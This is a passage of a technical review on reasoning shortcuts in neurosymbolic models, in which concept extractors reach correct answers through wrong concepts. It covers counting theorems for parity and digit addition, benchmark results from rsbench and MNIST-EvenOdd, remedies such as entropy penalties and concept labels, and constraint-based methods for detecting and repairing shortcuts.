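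| DER, 1% | 76.2 | 49.3 | 7.3 | 73.3 | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| DER, 10% | 77.5 | 49.5 | 6.8 | 75.1 | 19.2 | 26.1 |
| COOL, 0% | 38.8 | 24.1 | 4.9 | 70.7 | 8.5 | 25.6 |
| COOL, 1% | 67.9 | 77.7 | 53.2 | 83.2 | 85.9 | 91.1 |
| COOL, 10% | 70.7 | 80.2 | 57.1 | 85.2 | 87.9 | 91.9 |

With concept labels, DER's concept accuracy on digits stayed close to 50%, as expected if the shortcut lets the model read only the odd digits correctly. On the objects, its score for new combinations was close to the 25% expected from a model with two colours and two shapes. DER learned good concepts for the current task from the labels, but training on the next task corrupted those concepts.

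Rehearsing concepts without labels didn't help either, because COOL preserved the wrong concepts the model had learned. Combining rehearsal with labels worked with only 1% of the examples labelled, or about 30 per task for the digits and 12 for the objects.

On the digit tasks in the sequence, DER's answers were about 7 points more accurate than COOL's with 10% labels. Choosing a method by that score would mean picking DER, which fails on new sums. COOL is also far from perfect on new sums, at 57.1%. But getting a sum right usually requires getting both digits right, so a concept accuracy of 80% would give only about 64% on sums if errors on the two digits were independent.

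Forgetting can cause losses in continual learning even without shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues also built a sequence of nine digit-sum tasks whose data rule out shortcuts. DeepProbLog reached about 96% accuracy on answers and 99% on concepts when trained on all nine together, but only 6.9% and 6.7% when trained on them one after another with no defence against forgetting. COOL raised these to 71.9% and 84.5% without any concept labels, slightly above DER's 68.3% and 81.3%. The difference was larger on tasks the model had not yet trained on, where COOL beat an untrained network by an average of 83 points and DER beat it by 45.

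A concept bottleneck model did much worse on this sequence, even with concept labels for 10% of the examples. With COOL, it reached 78.1% on concepts but only 38.0% on answers. Its learned final layer lost the ability to add, which cannot happen to a fixed rule.

In the digit experiment, the network reads each image on its own, which keeps the concepts separate. The failure is that these concepts have the wrong meanings, so the results do not measure losses from entanglement. The object experiment is less clear-cut, because the network predicts an object's colour and shape together and could mix them. The researchers traced the losses to values that the model had merged or misnamed, but did not test for mixing.

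### Five kinds of model under new driving rules

Changing the rules is another way to test reuse, and Bortolotti and colleagues included such a test in rsbench, their suite of tasks with known shortcuts. The arithmetic tasks involve sums and systems of equations over handwritten digits. In the logic tasks, a model must decide whether handwritten bits satisfy a formula or whether coloured shapes follow a pattern. The driving tasks use real scenes from BDD-OIA and rendered ones from its counterpart, SDD-OIA. Most tasks come with a generator for new combinations of concepts, and a separate program counts a task's shortcuts before anyone trains a model.

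They compared two neurosymbolic systems, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, with three models that have no written rules: a concept bottleneck model given a few concept labels, an ordinary neural network, and a small network on top of CLIP, a pretrained model of images and text. The table gives F1 and collapse scores. The digit task resembles the even-and-odd sequence above, but the models learn both parts together. The last column gives scores for the ambulance's emergency rules on new driving scenes.

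| Model | Digits: answers | Digits: concepts | Digits: collapse | Driving: actions | Driving: concepts | Driving: collapse | Emergency: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Neural network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
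| CLIP | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

Every model did worse under the emergency rules. DeepProbLog lost 18 points and Logic Tensor Networks lost 10, although their concept and collapse scores were similar. DeepProbLog may have lost more because the emergency rules used more of the concepts it got wrong. The scores also vary between runs, with standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.06, so the gap may be partly due to chance.

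Wrong concepts may explain only part of the drop. Bortolotti and colleagues did not run a model with correct concepts on the emergency scenes, and they reported only action scores there, so it is unknown how much of the drop would remain if the concepts were right. Concept F1 and the collapse score also don't isolate entanglement, because separated concepts can be wrong or collapsed too. But DeepProbLog's collapse score of 0.86 on the driving task means that it used only about one in seven concept combinations, so renaming its concepts could not have repaired them.

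Across the five models, better concept scores did not come with better performance when the concepts were reused. The concept bottleneck model had the best concept score on the driving task but the worst emergency score, and CLIP had the reverse. The logic task with coloured shapes shows a similar mismatch even without a change of rules: CLIP scored 0.99 on answers and 0.32 on concepts, while the concept bottleneck model scored 0.36 on answers and 0.59 on concepts.

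Differences in design account for some of this. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the bottleneck model's poor answers to its linear final layer, which is too simple for these tasks. Only the two neurosymbolic systems have written rules that someone can replace, so the other models' emergency scores probably depend on how often the old and new rules agree.

The concept scores for CLIP and the neural network are also less certain than the others because these models don't output named concepts. The researchers estimated the scores with TCAV, which trains a linear classifier on a network's internal activity to detect each concept. TCAV can miss a concept that the network represents nonlinearly, so CLIP's concepts may be better than its score of 0.43 suggests.

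## Parity and digit sums, where separation removed every shortcut

In the continual-learning experiment, DeepProbLog read each digit separately and still learned the wrong digits. But in 2023, Marconato and colleagues got a different result on two other tasks, finding the parity of three bits and the sum of two handwritten digits. Almost every network that read the whole input together learned a reasoning shortcut, while none that read the parts separately did. This is the strongest evidence that separation protects concepts. They also proved a theorem that explains the result by counting the shortcuts available to a network.

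### The counting theorem

Suppose an extractor always commits to one concept vector, and outputs the same vector for all inputs with the same true concepts. Its behaviour then amounts to a map α from true concept vectors to learned ones. Let β(c) be the label that the rules derive from the concept vector c. The theorem gives the number of such extractors that reach the best possible training score:

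N = Σ_{α ∈ A} 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every true concept vector g in the training data]

Here A is the set of maps that the network can learn, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so N is the number of maps that leave every training label correct. The correct map, α(g) = g, is always one of them, and the other N − 1 are shortcuts. For the car that stops for a red light or a pedestrian, N is 27.

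The theorem assumes that each input determines its true concepts, which fails if a parked van hides a pedestrian from the camera. It also assumes that the rules give exactly one label for each concept vector, which fails if they allow a car either to wait or to turn. The model's list of concepts and values must match the true one. Finally, the training score is an average over unlimited data, so the theorem describes the best possible solutions, not the solution a given training run will find.

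N does not count extractors that spread probability over several concept vectors, or that assign different concepts to neat and untidy versions of the same digit. But for DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss, Marconato and colleagues proved that every optimal solution is a mixture of the maps that N counts. So if N is 1, any model with the best possible score has the correct concepts.

Separation affects only A, the set of maps the network can learn, because A depends on the network's design. The rules determine β, and the data determine which concept vectors the condition has to cover. A network that reads the parts separately can learn far fewer maps, so fewer of them can be shortcuts.

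### The parity of three bits

The parity of three bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Of the eight possible bit vectors, four have parity 0 and four have parity 1.

If the network can learn any map, it can read each of the eight vectors as any of the four with the same parity. That gives 4⁸ = 65,536 maps that preserve every label (written as 4⁴ · 4⁴ in the paper's appendix). Only 4! · 4! = 576 of them keep all eight vectors distinct. The rest, more than 99%, merge at least two vectors, so renaming the outputs could not recover the original bits.

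Now suppose each bit has its own map. Each map can copy the bit, invert it, always output 0, or always output 1, so there are 4³ = 64 combinations for the three bits. A constant output can't work for any bit, because changing that bit changes the correct label but not the prediction. Each inversion reverses the predicted parity, so the number of inversions must be even. The four remaining combinations are the correct one and the three that invert two bits.

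If all three bits share one map, even these three shortcuts disappear. The network would have to invert all three bits or none, and inverting all three gives the wrong parity. The appendix proves this with just two training examples. The vector 000 has parity 0, so the network must read 0 as 0, because three 1s would have parity 1. The vector 001 has parity 1, so the network must also read 1 as 1.

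This argument depends on the number of bits being odd. With two bits, a shared network that inverts both still predicts every label correctly, because the two inversions cancel. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues use this case to show that a shortcut can remain even when one network processes each part separately and the data are complete. For k bits, separate maps leave 2^(k−1) solutions, while a shared map leaves one if k is odd and two if k is even.

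### The sum of two digits

Digit addition has 100 possible pairs of digits and 19 possible sums. If n_s is the number of pairs with sum s, an unrestricted network can read each of those pairs as any of the n_s, which gives n_s to the power n_s possibilities for that sum. There is one pair with sum 0, two with sum 1, and so on up to ten with sum 9, after which the numbers fall again. Multiplying over all the sums gives

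N = (1¹ · 2² · 3³ · … · 9⁹)² · 10¹⁰ ≈ 4.7 × 10⁷⁸,

which agrees with the appendix. One of these maps swaps the two digits in every pair. Another reads every pair with sum 9 as 0 and 9, and leaves all other pairs alone.

If the two digits have separate maps, only the correct mapping fits the examples. Because no digit is negative, 0 + 0 = 0 forces both maps to send 0 to 0. Then 0 + 7 = 7 and 7 + 0 = 7 force both to send 7 to 7, and the same argument works for every other digit. If the two digits share a map, the ten sums 0 + 0, 1 + 1, …, 9 + 9 are enough, since twice the learned digit must equal twice the true one. The appendix uses this shorter argument.

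The table gives the number of maps that leave every label correct when the data include all combinations. Each count includes the correct map.

| Task | Any map | Separate map for each part | One shared map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of two bits | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Parity of three bits | 65,536 | 4 | 1 |
| Parity of four bits | about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 8 | 2 |
| Sum of two digits | about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ | 1 | 1 |

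Separation removes most of the shortcuts in every row. It removes all of them for addition, but for parity it leaves some that only sharing can remove, and sharing removes all of those only when the number of bits is odd.

### Thirty near-optimal runs

To test these predictions, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks on three-bit parity and on digit addition. The training data covered every combination of concepts, so missing combinations could not cause shortcuts.

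In the parity task, the network received the true bits instead of images. The joint version, which took all the bits together, had one hidden layer with three units. The separated version was a linear layer with a weight and a bias. The addition task had 42,000 training examples. The joint version took both digits as a single image and produced ten scores for each digit. The separated version applied one network to each digit in turn.

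The separated digit network's success can't be due to having fewer weights, because its layer sizes imply about 680,000, compared with about 218,000 for the joint network.

For each system, the researchers trained models from different random seeds until 30 had reached a likelihood of at least 0.95. The table gives the percentage of these models that had learned a shortcut.

| System | Parity, joint | Parity, separated | Addition, joint | Addition, separated |
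|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 100% | 0% | 96.7% | 0% |
| Semantic Loss | 100% | 0% | 82.9% | 0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The 82.9% figure for the Semantic Loss doesn't fit the description, because no whole number of models out of 30 gives that percentage. The total must have been different, and 29 out of 35, for example, would match.

Selecting near-optimal runs makes sense because only these come close to meeting the definition of a shortcut. But the percentages therefore don't describe ordinary training runs, and the paper doesn't report how many runs fell below the threshold.

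The selection also makes the zeros less surprising. If only the correct map preserves all the labels, a model with wrong concepts will usually fail to reach the threshold. For example, a shared digit network that always misread 7 would get every sum involving a 7 wrong, which is 19 of the 100 pairs. A shared parity network that inverted its bits would get every label wrong. So the zeros mostly confirm the theorem. The experiment also shows that separated networks can reach near-optimal scores in practice, and that joint networks with equally good scores nearly always have the wrong concepts.

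The theorem alone is not enough to predict how often joint networks fail, because N is only the number of solutions and does not include their probabilities. If training picked one of the 65,536 parity maps at random, the chance of finding the correct one at least once in 90 runs would be about 0.1%. The parity result is consistent with this, although a network with three hidden units may not be able to learn all those maps.

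For addition, a random choice among 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ maps would essentially never be correct. Yet one in 30 DeepProbLog models and about one in six Semantic Loss models avoided the shortcuts, so training must favour the correct map to some extent. One likely reason is that a convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, which makes it easier to classify a digit the same way on both sides. But this preference was much too weak to rely on.

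### What sharing one network adds

Marconato and colleagues call their change disentanglement, but using the same network for every part restricts the model more than the factorisation does. The factorisation allows one bit to be correct and another inverted, as long as each learned bit depends only on its own true bit. A shared network gives identical inputs the same output, so its 0 and 1 mean the same thing in every position.

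For three-bit parity with separate maps, three of the four solutions are shortcuts. If training chose evenly among the four, the chance that all 30 models would be correct is (1/4)³⁰, or about one in 10¹⁸. The zeros in the parity column are therefore evidence for separation combined with sharing, not for separation alone. For addition, the theorem predicts that two separate digit networks would also have avoided every shortcut, but the experiment didn't test this.

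Separation without sharing failed on the parity of four handwritten bits, where DeepProbLog's concept accuracy was 0.51. Eight solutions preserve every label: one inverts no bits (100% concept accuracy), six invert two (50%), and one inverts all four (0%). A model that picked among them evenly would average 50%, which helps to explain DeepProbLog's score. Bortolotti and colleagues likewise concluded that training had no inherent preference for the correct solution over the shortcuts.

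A few concept labels would solve this problem. If a network processes each bit separately, one labelled example of a bit shows whether the network has inverted it. Labels for three of the four bits would be enough, because the parity then determines the fourth. In a network that processes all the bits together, one labelled vector constrains only how the network maps that vector and leaves the other fifteen unconstrained.

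Sharing also applies less widely than separation. It suits digits because every position has the same ten possible values and a 7 looks like a 7 wherever it appears. "Red light" and "pedestrian" are different properties, so a single yes-or-no detector can't detect both. An extractor can still keep the two concepts separate, but each needs its own output, and nothing then forces the extractor to use their names consistently. Separation without sharing was enough for the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian", but it would not be enough for a parity-like rule over the same two concepts.

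### When the labels are only nearly perfect

The counting theorem applies to models with the best possible score, which real models rarely reach. Statistical learning theory can also be applied to imperfect models, using *risk*, the average loss on new examples. *Label risk* measures errors in the answers, and *concept risk* measures errors in the concepts. Marconato and colleagues' survey presents two results about when low label risk guarantees low concept risk.

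The negative result, by Yang and colleagues (2024), concerns extractors with no restrictions on their design. It uses *knowledge complexity*, the average number of concept vectors that a correct label rules out. If there are M possible concept vectors, the maximum is M − 1, reached when each label leaves only one possible vector. Whenever knowledge complexity is below this maximum, some extractor has zero label risk and unbounded concept risk.

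In three-bit parity, a label rules out four of the eight vectors, but it would have to rule out seven to identify the right one. In digit addition, a sum rules out an average of 93.3 of the 100 pairs if all pairs are equally common, and it would have to rule out 99. Addition therefore comes much closer to determining its concepts, but an unrestricted extractor can still get them badly wrong.

The concept loss is "unbounded" because it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the extractor gives to the true concept vector, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. An extractor that reads "3 and 4" as "4 and 3" with near certainty has a very large concept loss on that example and no label loss. The theorem proves that a perfect label score gives no guarantee about the concepts, but it does not imply that training will find such an extractor or that most of the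 extractor's concepts will be wrong.

The positive result comes from Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*. They consider inputs with k parts and a single network that reads each part separately, as in the experiment on digit addition. Risk now simply means the proportion of errors. Their condition on the rules is *k-unambiguity*: if all k parts have the same value, the label must reveal which value it is. Formally, for any two different values c and c′,

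β(c, c, …, c) ≠ β(c′, c′, …, c′).

Addition meets this condition, since 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 have different sums. Three-bit parity also meets it, because 000 has parity 0 and 111 has parity 1, but two-bit parity does not, because 00 and 11 both have parity 0. This matches the counts for a shared map, where a shortcut remains for two bits but not for three.

When the condition holds, the concept risk R_C and the label risk R_Y satisfy

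R_C ≤ O(R_Y^(1/k)) as R_Y approaches 0.

A simple case shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose the network reads a 4 as a 9 with probability p, and the parts of the input are independent. Given an input of k 4s, it reads all of them as 9s with probability p^k. By k-unambiguity, every such mistake produces a wrong label, so the label risk is at least a constant times p^k. Therefore, p is at most a constant times the k-th root of the label risk.

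The guarantee gets weaker as the number of parts grows. Ignoring the constant, a label risk of 0.0001 bounds the concept risk at 0.01 for two digits, but at 0.1 for four. The amount of data needed for the guarantee grows roughly as 1/ε^k, where k is the number of parts and ε is the acceptable concept risk. Reducing ε from 10% to 1% therefore takes about 100 times as much data for two digits and 10,000 times as much for four. These are upper bounds, and training may need much less data.

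If the rules are k-ambiguous, a network can have zero label risk and get every concept wrong, as the inverted two-bit network does. But this doesn't happen with every set of training data. Subtracting one digit from another, for example, is 2-ambiguous because any digit minus itself is 0. If the data contain only pairs of 3s, a network could read every 3 as a 7 and still answer correctly. If the data contain all pairs of digits, a shared network can only shift every digit by the same amount, and any shift would push either 0 or 9 out of range, so only the correct map remains. Ruling out k-ambiguity is therefore useful as a general guarantee, but a k-ambiguous task may still have no shortcuts with the data at hand.

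According to Marconato and colleagues, He and Li (2025) showed that the concept error with unlimited data depends on how much the possible solutions disagree. In three-bit parity with separate maps, each bit is inverted in two of the four solutions, so the labels don't determine the meaning of any bit. In other tasks, the solutions may disagree on only some of the concepts.

### Counting shortcuts before training

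Hand counts like those for parity and addition become impractical when the rules are complicated. Bortolotti and colleagues' rsbench includes a program, countrss, that does the counting automatically.

The program represents a map as a table of yes-or-no entries. Each entry states whether the model reads a particular true value, such as "the first bit is 0", as a particular learned value, such as "the second bit is 1". The program then writes a logical formula with two main requirements:

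- The model reads each true value as exactly one learned value.
- For every combination of concepts in the training data, the learned concepts lead to the correct label.

Each way of filling in the table that satisfies the formula is one map that preserves the labels. A *model counter*, a standard tool in automated reasoning, counts these solutions. The count is exact for small tasks. For larger ones, the program uses an approximate counter whose answer is within a chosen margin of error with high probability.

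On three-bit parity with complete data, countrss counts 24 maps, although the factorisation leaves only four. It also counts maps that reorder the concepts, so the first learned bit may represent the third true bit. Three bits have six possible orders, and 6 × 4 = 24. The factorisation treats five of these orders as entangled. For the conjunction of three bits, which is 1 only if all of them are 1, the count is six. All six maps are reorderings, because inverting any bit would change some of the labels.

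Bortolotti and colleagues also counted the maps that fit a single training example. For parity, there are 192, because each of the six orders allows 4³ = 64 combinations of maps for the individual bits, and half of these give the right parity for one example. For the conjunction, 48 maps fit if the example's label is 1, since all three learned bits must then be 1, and 336 fit if the label is 0.

The program must rely on the assumption that each learned concept depends on only one true concept, because the table would otherwise be far too large. The driving task SDD-OIA has 21 yes-or-no concepts, which give 42 true values and 42 learned ones, so a table that pairs single values has 42 × 42 = 1,764 entries. Without the assumption, a map can treat every combination of concepts differently, so the table would need a row for each of the 2²¹ combinations, with 21 learned bits in each row, or about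 44 million entries. Marconato and colleagues note that such an encoding would be orders of magnitude too large for current solvers.

For unrestricted networks, a formula can sometimes give the count without the program. If the data include every combination, the count is the product of nⁿ over all labels, where n is the number of concept vectors with that label. Bortolotti and colleagues extended this approach to incomplete data, where a network can read each missing combination as anything. Intermediate cases, such as a network that mixes a few related concepts but keeps the others separate, are harder.

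Checking whether a task has any shortcuts doesn't require counting them all. According to Marconato and colleagues, Takemura and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure that checks whether the constraints allow only the intended map. They also identified a simpler necessary condition, that exchanging two concept values must never turn one valid map into another. Two-bit parity with a shared network does not meet this condition, because exchanging 0 and 1 turns the correct map into the inverted one. A task that meets the condition may still have shortcuts.

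A low count from countrss can be misleading if the extractor does not keep its concepts separate. For the car that stops for a red light or a pedestrian, the program's assumptions allow only the correct map and the one that swaps the two names. A network that looks at the whole scene can learn any of the 27 maps that fit the labels.

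## Swapped digits, where separated concepts still meant the wrong thing

A network that reads each digit separately has no shortcuts in digit addition if it trains on every pair of digits. If many pairs are missing, it can answer every training example correctly and still misread every digit. Marconato and colleagues showed this in 2023 with models whose design guaranteed separated concepts, and their results are the main evidence that separating concepts is not enough to give them the right meaning.

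### Four digits and sixty readings

The smallest example is a training set with only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Marconato and colleagues point out in their survey that a model could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right.

Any two digits that add up to 9 can replace 4 and 5, which gives ten options, and any two that add up to 5 can replace 3 and 2, which gives six. So 60 readings fit the data, and 59 of them are shortcuts. All 60 are separated, since the network reads each digit independently of the other. The table shows how many readings remain after adding more information.

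| Training examples | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 | 60 |
| The same, with 5 + 5 = 10 | 6 |
| The same, with 5 + 3 = 8 | 6 |
| The same, with both extra sums | 1 |
| The two original pairs, with their products as well | 4 |
| The two original pairs with their products, and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

Either extra sum, 5 + 5 = 10 or 5 + 3 = 8, rules out the reading above, which gives 6 + 6 = 12 for the first and 6 + 1 = 7 for the second. But each sum alone leaves five other shortcuts. With only 5 + 5 = 10, the network can still misread 3 and 2. The sum 5 + 3 = 8 connects the two pairs, but the network can still read 5 as 6, 4 as 3, 3 as 2 and 2 as 3.

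Asking for the product also rules out the original reading, because 3 × 6 is 18, not 20. But swapping 4 and 5, or 3 and 2, changes neither their sum nor their product. A second question about the same images therefore helps only if its answer depends on which image shows which digit.

### Sixteen pairs out of a hundred

Marconato and colleagues tested this problem at a larger scale with MNIST-EvenOdd, a task that uses images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its 6,720 training examples cover only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. These come from eight sums, with the digits in either order:

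- 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12
- 1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10 and 3 + 9 = 12

The even sums, which misled DeepProbLog in the continual-learning experiment, allow six readings of the even digits, and the odd sums allow six readings of the odd digits. No sum connects the two groups, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 readings in total. Marconato and colleagues count 7 × 7 = 49 in their appendix, but solving the equations gives 36. This agrees with *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, in which Takemura and colleagues used a program to find 35 shortcuts, since the correct reading is not a shortcut.

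Within each group, the digits are either all right or all wrong, because changing the value of one forces a change in the other four. In 25 of the 36 readings, all ten digits are wrong.

Only one of the 35 shortcuts gives each digit its own name. It swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and 4 with 9, so digits below 5 go up by five and the others go down by five. Every training pair has one digit below 5 and one that isn't, so the two errors cancel. They also cancel in half of all 100 possible pairs. In the other half, the sum is wrong by ten, so the model would answer 17 for 3 + 4.

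The researchers trained DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks ten times each. Their average F1 scores out of 100 were 85.1, 99.3 and 98.1 on the answers, but 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on the concepts.

Scores this low mean the models misread almost every digit. If all 36 readings had been equally likely to result from training, about three runs in ten would have got at least five digits right. The worse readings were evidently more likely, though it's unclear why. DeepProbLog's answers were also too inaccurate to have come from a perfect shortcut, so some of its errors must have another cause. The other two systems answered almost perfectly.

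### Three remedies and the one-to-one swap

Marconato and colleagues tried three remedies, alone and in combination.

The first is *reconstruction*. A second network, called a decoder, tries to redraw the input from the learned concepts c and some extra variables z, which describe style, such as the slant of the handwriting. Training adds the penalty

R(x) = −E[log p(x | c, z)],

which is large when the decoder can't reproduce the image x. If the extractor reads both 4 and 9 as "9", the decoder doesn't know which digit to draw. This discourages collapse, as long as the style variables don't secretly record the digit. But reconstruction can't detect a one-to-one swap. If the extractor always reads 4 as "9" and 9 as "4", the decoder simply learns to draw a 4 when it receives "9". In MNIST-EvenOdd, a decoder that redraws each digit from its own concept would in theory eliminate 34 of the 35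 shortcuts and leave the swap.

The second remedy is the *entropy penalty* from the dashcam experiment. For k concepts, it is

1 − (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_k)/k,

where H_i measures how evenly the i-th concept uses its values across the data, from 0 for a single value to 1 for a perfectly even spread. If the training pairs are equally common, correct concepts give a penalty of about 0.02. A reading that merges the ten digits into the five even ones gives about 0.32. The swap gives exactly the same penalty as the correct reading, because it only exchanges digits that are equally common in the training data.

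*Concept supervision* can distinguish the swap from the correct reading. The researchers provided concept labels only for 4 and 9, which in theory is enough because the sums then determine the other digits. The table gives the F1 scores for answers, then for concepts.

| Remedies | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
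| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Entropy | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 75.4 / 0.2 | 99.6 / 0.1 | 97.9 / 38.1 |
| Reconstruction and concept labels | 84.0 / 1.9 | 99.3 / 61.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Entropy and concept labels | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

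According to Marconato and colleagues, a concept score below about 95 usually indicates a shortcut. Only three of the 24 results are above that level, and all three used both entropy and concept labels.

The theory accounts for the failure of reconstruction and entropy, but not of concept labels. With labels for 4 and 9, only the correct reading can achieve the best possible score on both the answers and the labels. Yet DeepProbLog's concept score stayed at 0.1. If it had learned just the two labelled digits, its average over ten digits would have been up to 20, so it can't have learned even those. The Semantic Loss scored 21.5, about what a model would get by learning only the labelled digits.

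The problem there is optimisation. A correct solution exists and scores better than any shortcut, but training doesn't reach it. As is common in this field, the researchers picked the training settings that gave the best answers on validation data. This may have contributed to the problem, because good answers don't show whether a model has learned the correct concepts or a shortcut. Choosing a remedy the same way would also go wrong. For DeepProbLog, it would favour the entropy penalty alone, which scored 98.1 on answers and 0.1 on concepts, over all three remedies together, which scored 95.4 on answers and 96.2 on concepts.

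Entropy and labels probably work well together because entropy discourages collapse, while labels distinguish the correct reading from the swap. But this combination didn't work for the Semantic Loss, whose best concept score, 61.5, came from reconstruction and labels. The researchers suggest that the Semantic Loss is harder to correct because its extra neural layer, which predicts the answer, makes it more flexible than the other systems.

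### Learning the sum and the product together

*Multi-task learning* trains one concept extractor on several tasks. In theory, this has the same effect as joining the tasks' rules with "and". An interpretation of the concepts remains possible only if it gives the right answers on every task, so the method can remove shortcuts without concept labels.

Marconato and colleagues built MNIST-AddMul, which has only three pairs of digits: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. If the model learns only their sums, it can take one shortcut, reading 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. If it learns only their products, it must read 0 correctly but can swap 1 and 3. It can also read 2 as anything, because 2 appears only multiplied by 0.

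These two sets of shortcuts don't overlap. The sum shortcut gives 0 × 4 = 0 for the product of 1 and 3, and swapping 1 and 3 gives the wrong sum for 0 and 1. The sum 0 + 2 = 2 then determines the meaning of 2. The table gives the F1 scores for answers, then concepts, averaged over ten runs.

| Training task | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum only | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
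| Product only | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
| Both | 100.0 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

When trained on the product alone, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks never predicted the digit 2 correctly. Their concept scores of 76 and 78 are close to the score of a model that reads three of the four digits correctly. When trained on both tasks, all three systems learned nearly perfect concepts, so adding the second task worked in practice as well as in theory, unlike concept supervision in MNIST-EvenOdd.

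This approach requires a second task that breaks the remaining symmetry, and a second set of answers for the same images. Such a task is easy to find in arithmetic. Using products as the second task would also eliminate all 35 shortcuts in MNIST-EvenOdd, although the experiment didn't test this. In driving, an extra task might require new annotations for thousands of scenes.

### When the rules allow only one meaning

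Takemura and colleagues treat such cases as constraint satisfaction problems. The unknowns are the meanings the network gives to each kind of input, such as images of a 4, and the constraints come from the rules and the training examples.

Takemura and colleagues quickly test for a second solution by exchanging two meanings. For example, if the only constraints are that 0 and 3 add up to 3 and that 1 and 2 add up to 3, exchanging 1 and 2 gives another solution. They call a set of constraints *discriminative* if exchanging two meanings in a valid one-to-one mapping never gives another solution.

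This property is necessary but not sufficient for ruling out shortcuts. The counterexample has three values arranged in a circle and requires each input's value to be one step after the previous input's. Rock, paper, scissors has the same structure. Suppose a network takes pictures of two hands as input and is trained only on who wins. If it swaps any two signs, such as rock and paper, it gets the winner wrong when those two meet. But if it reads rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock, every result stays the same. A test of pairwise swaps misses this shortcut because it changes three meanings at once.

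In MNIST-EvenOdd, several exchanges made at once can cause the same problem. Exchanging only 4 and 9 changes a training sum, because 4 + 6 = 10 becomes 9 + 6 = 15. Every other single exchange also changes a training sum, so the task passes the test. But exchanging all five pairs of digits at once preserves every training sum.

Another possible but unreliable warning sign is a set of constraints that splits into unconnected groups, as the even and odd sums do. The meanings in each group can then change independently. But rock, paper, scissors is fully connected and still has shortcuts, while some tasks with unconnected groups have none if every value must have a different name. Takemura and colleagues leave open which simple conditions would guarantee a unique meaning.

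### Checking and repairing a set of rules

Without a simple guarantee, the alternative is to search for a second solution. Takemura and colleagues do this with answer set programming, a form of logic programming suited to listing every solution to a set of conditions. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Check that the intended meanings satisfy every constraint. If they don't, the rules or the data contain a mistake.
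2. Exclude the intended meanings and search for any other solution.
3. If there is none, report that the task has no shortcuts. Otherwise, list the shortcuts.

In the worst case, this check is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution, and no fast general method for that is known. In practice, each check took about half a second or less, although the program stopped after finding 10,000 shortcuts.

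A second procedure repairs the task. It picks a shortcut, finds an input whose meaning is wrong under that shortcut, and adds a constraint that fixes the meaning of that input. In a real system, someone could add the constraint by labelling examples of the concept. The procedure then checks for shortcuts again and repeats these steps until none remain. It doesn't always find the smallest repair, because finding that is another hard problem.

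The table gives their results for eight tasks from rsbench. The third column counts only shortcuts that give every input a different meaning.

| Task | Shortcuts | One-to-one shortcuts | Meanings fixed by the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR (parity) | 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| MNIST-Half (sums of digits from 0 to 4) | 2 | 0 | 1 of 5 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 35 | 1 | 2 of 10 |
| MNIST-Math (equations) | 4 | 0 | 1 of 4 |
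| Kandinsky (patterns of shapes) | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 of 8 |
| CLE4EVR (rendered objects) | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | repair failed |
| BDD-OIA (real driving scenes) | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 of 21 |
| SDD-OIA (rendered driving scenes) | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | repair failed |

The arithmetic tasks needed only one or two labels, because once one digit is known, the sums help determine the others. For Kandinsky and BDD-OIA, the procedure fixed every meaning, so the rules saved no labelling. These results may be too pessimistic, since the tests outside arithmetic used two to eight artificial examples per task. A full training set adds constraints, which can only reduce the number of shortcuts.

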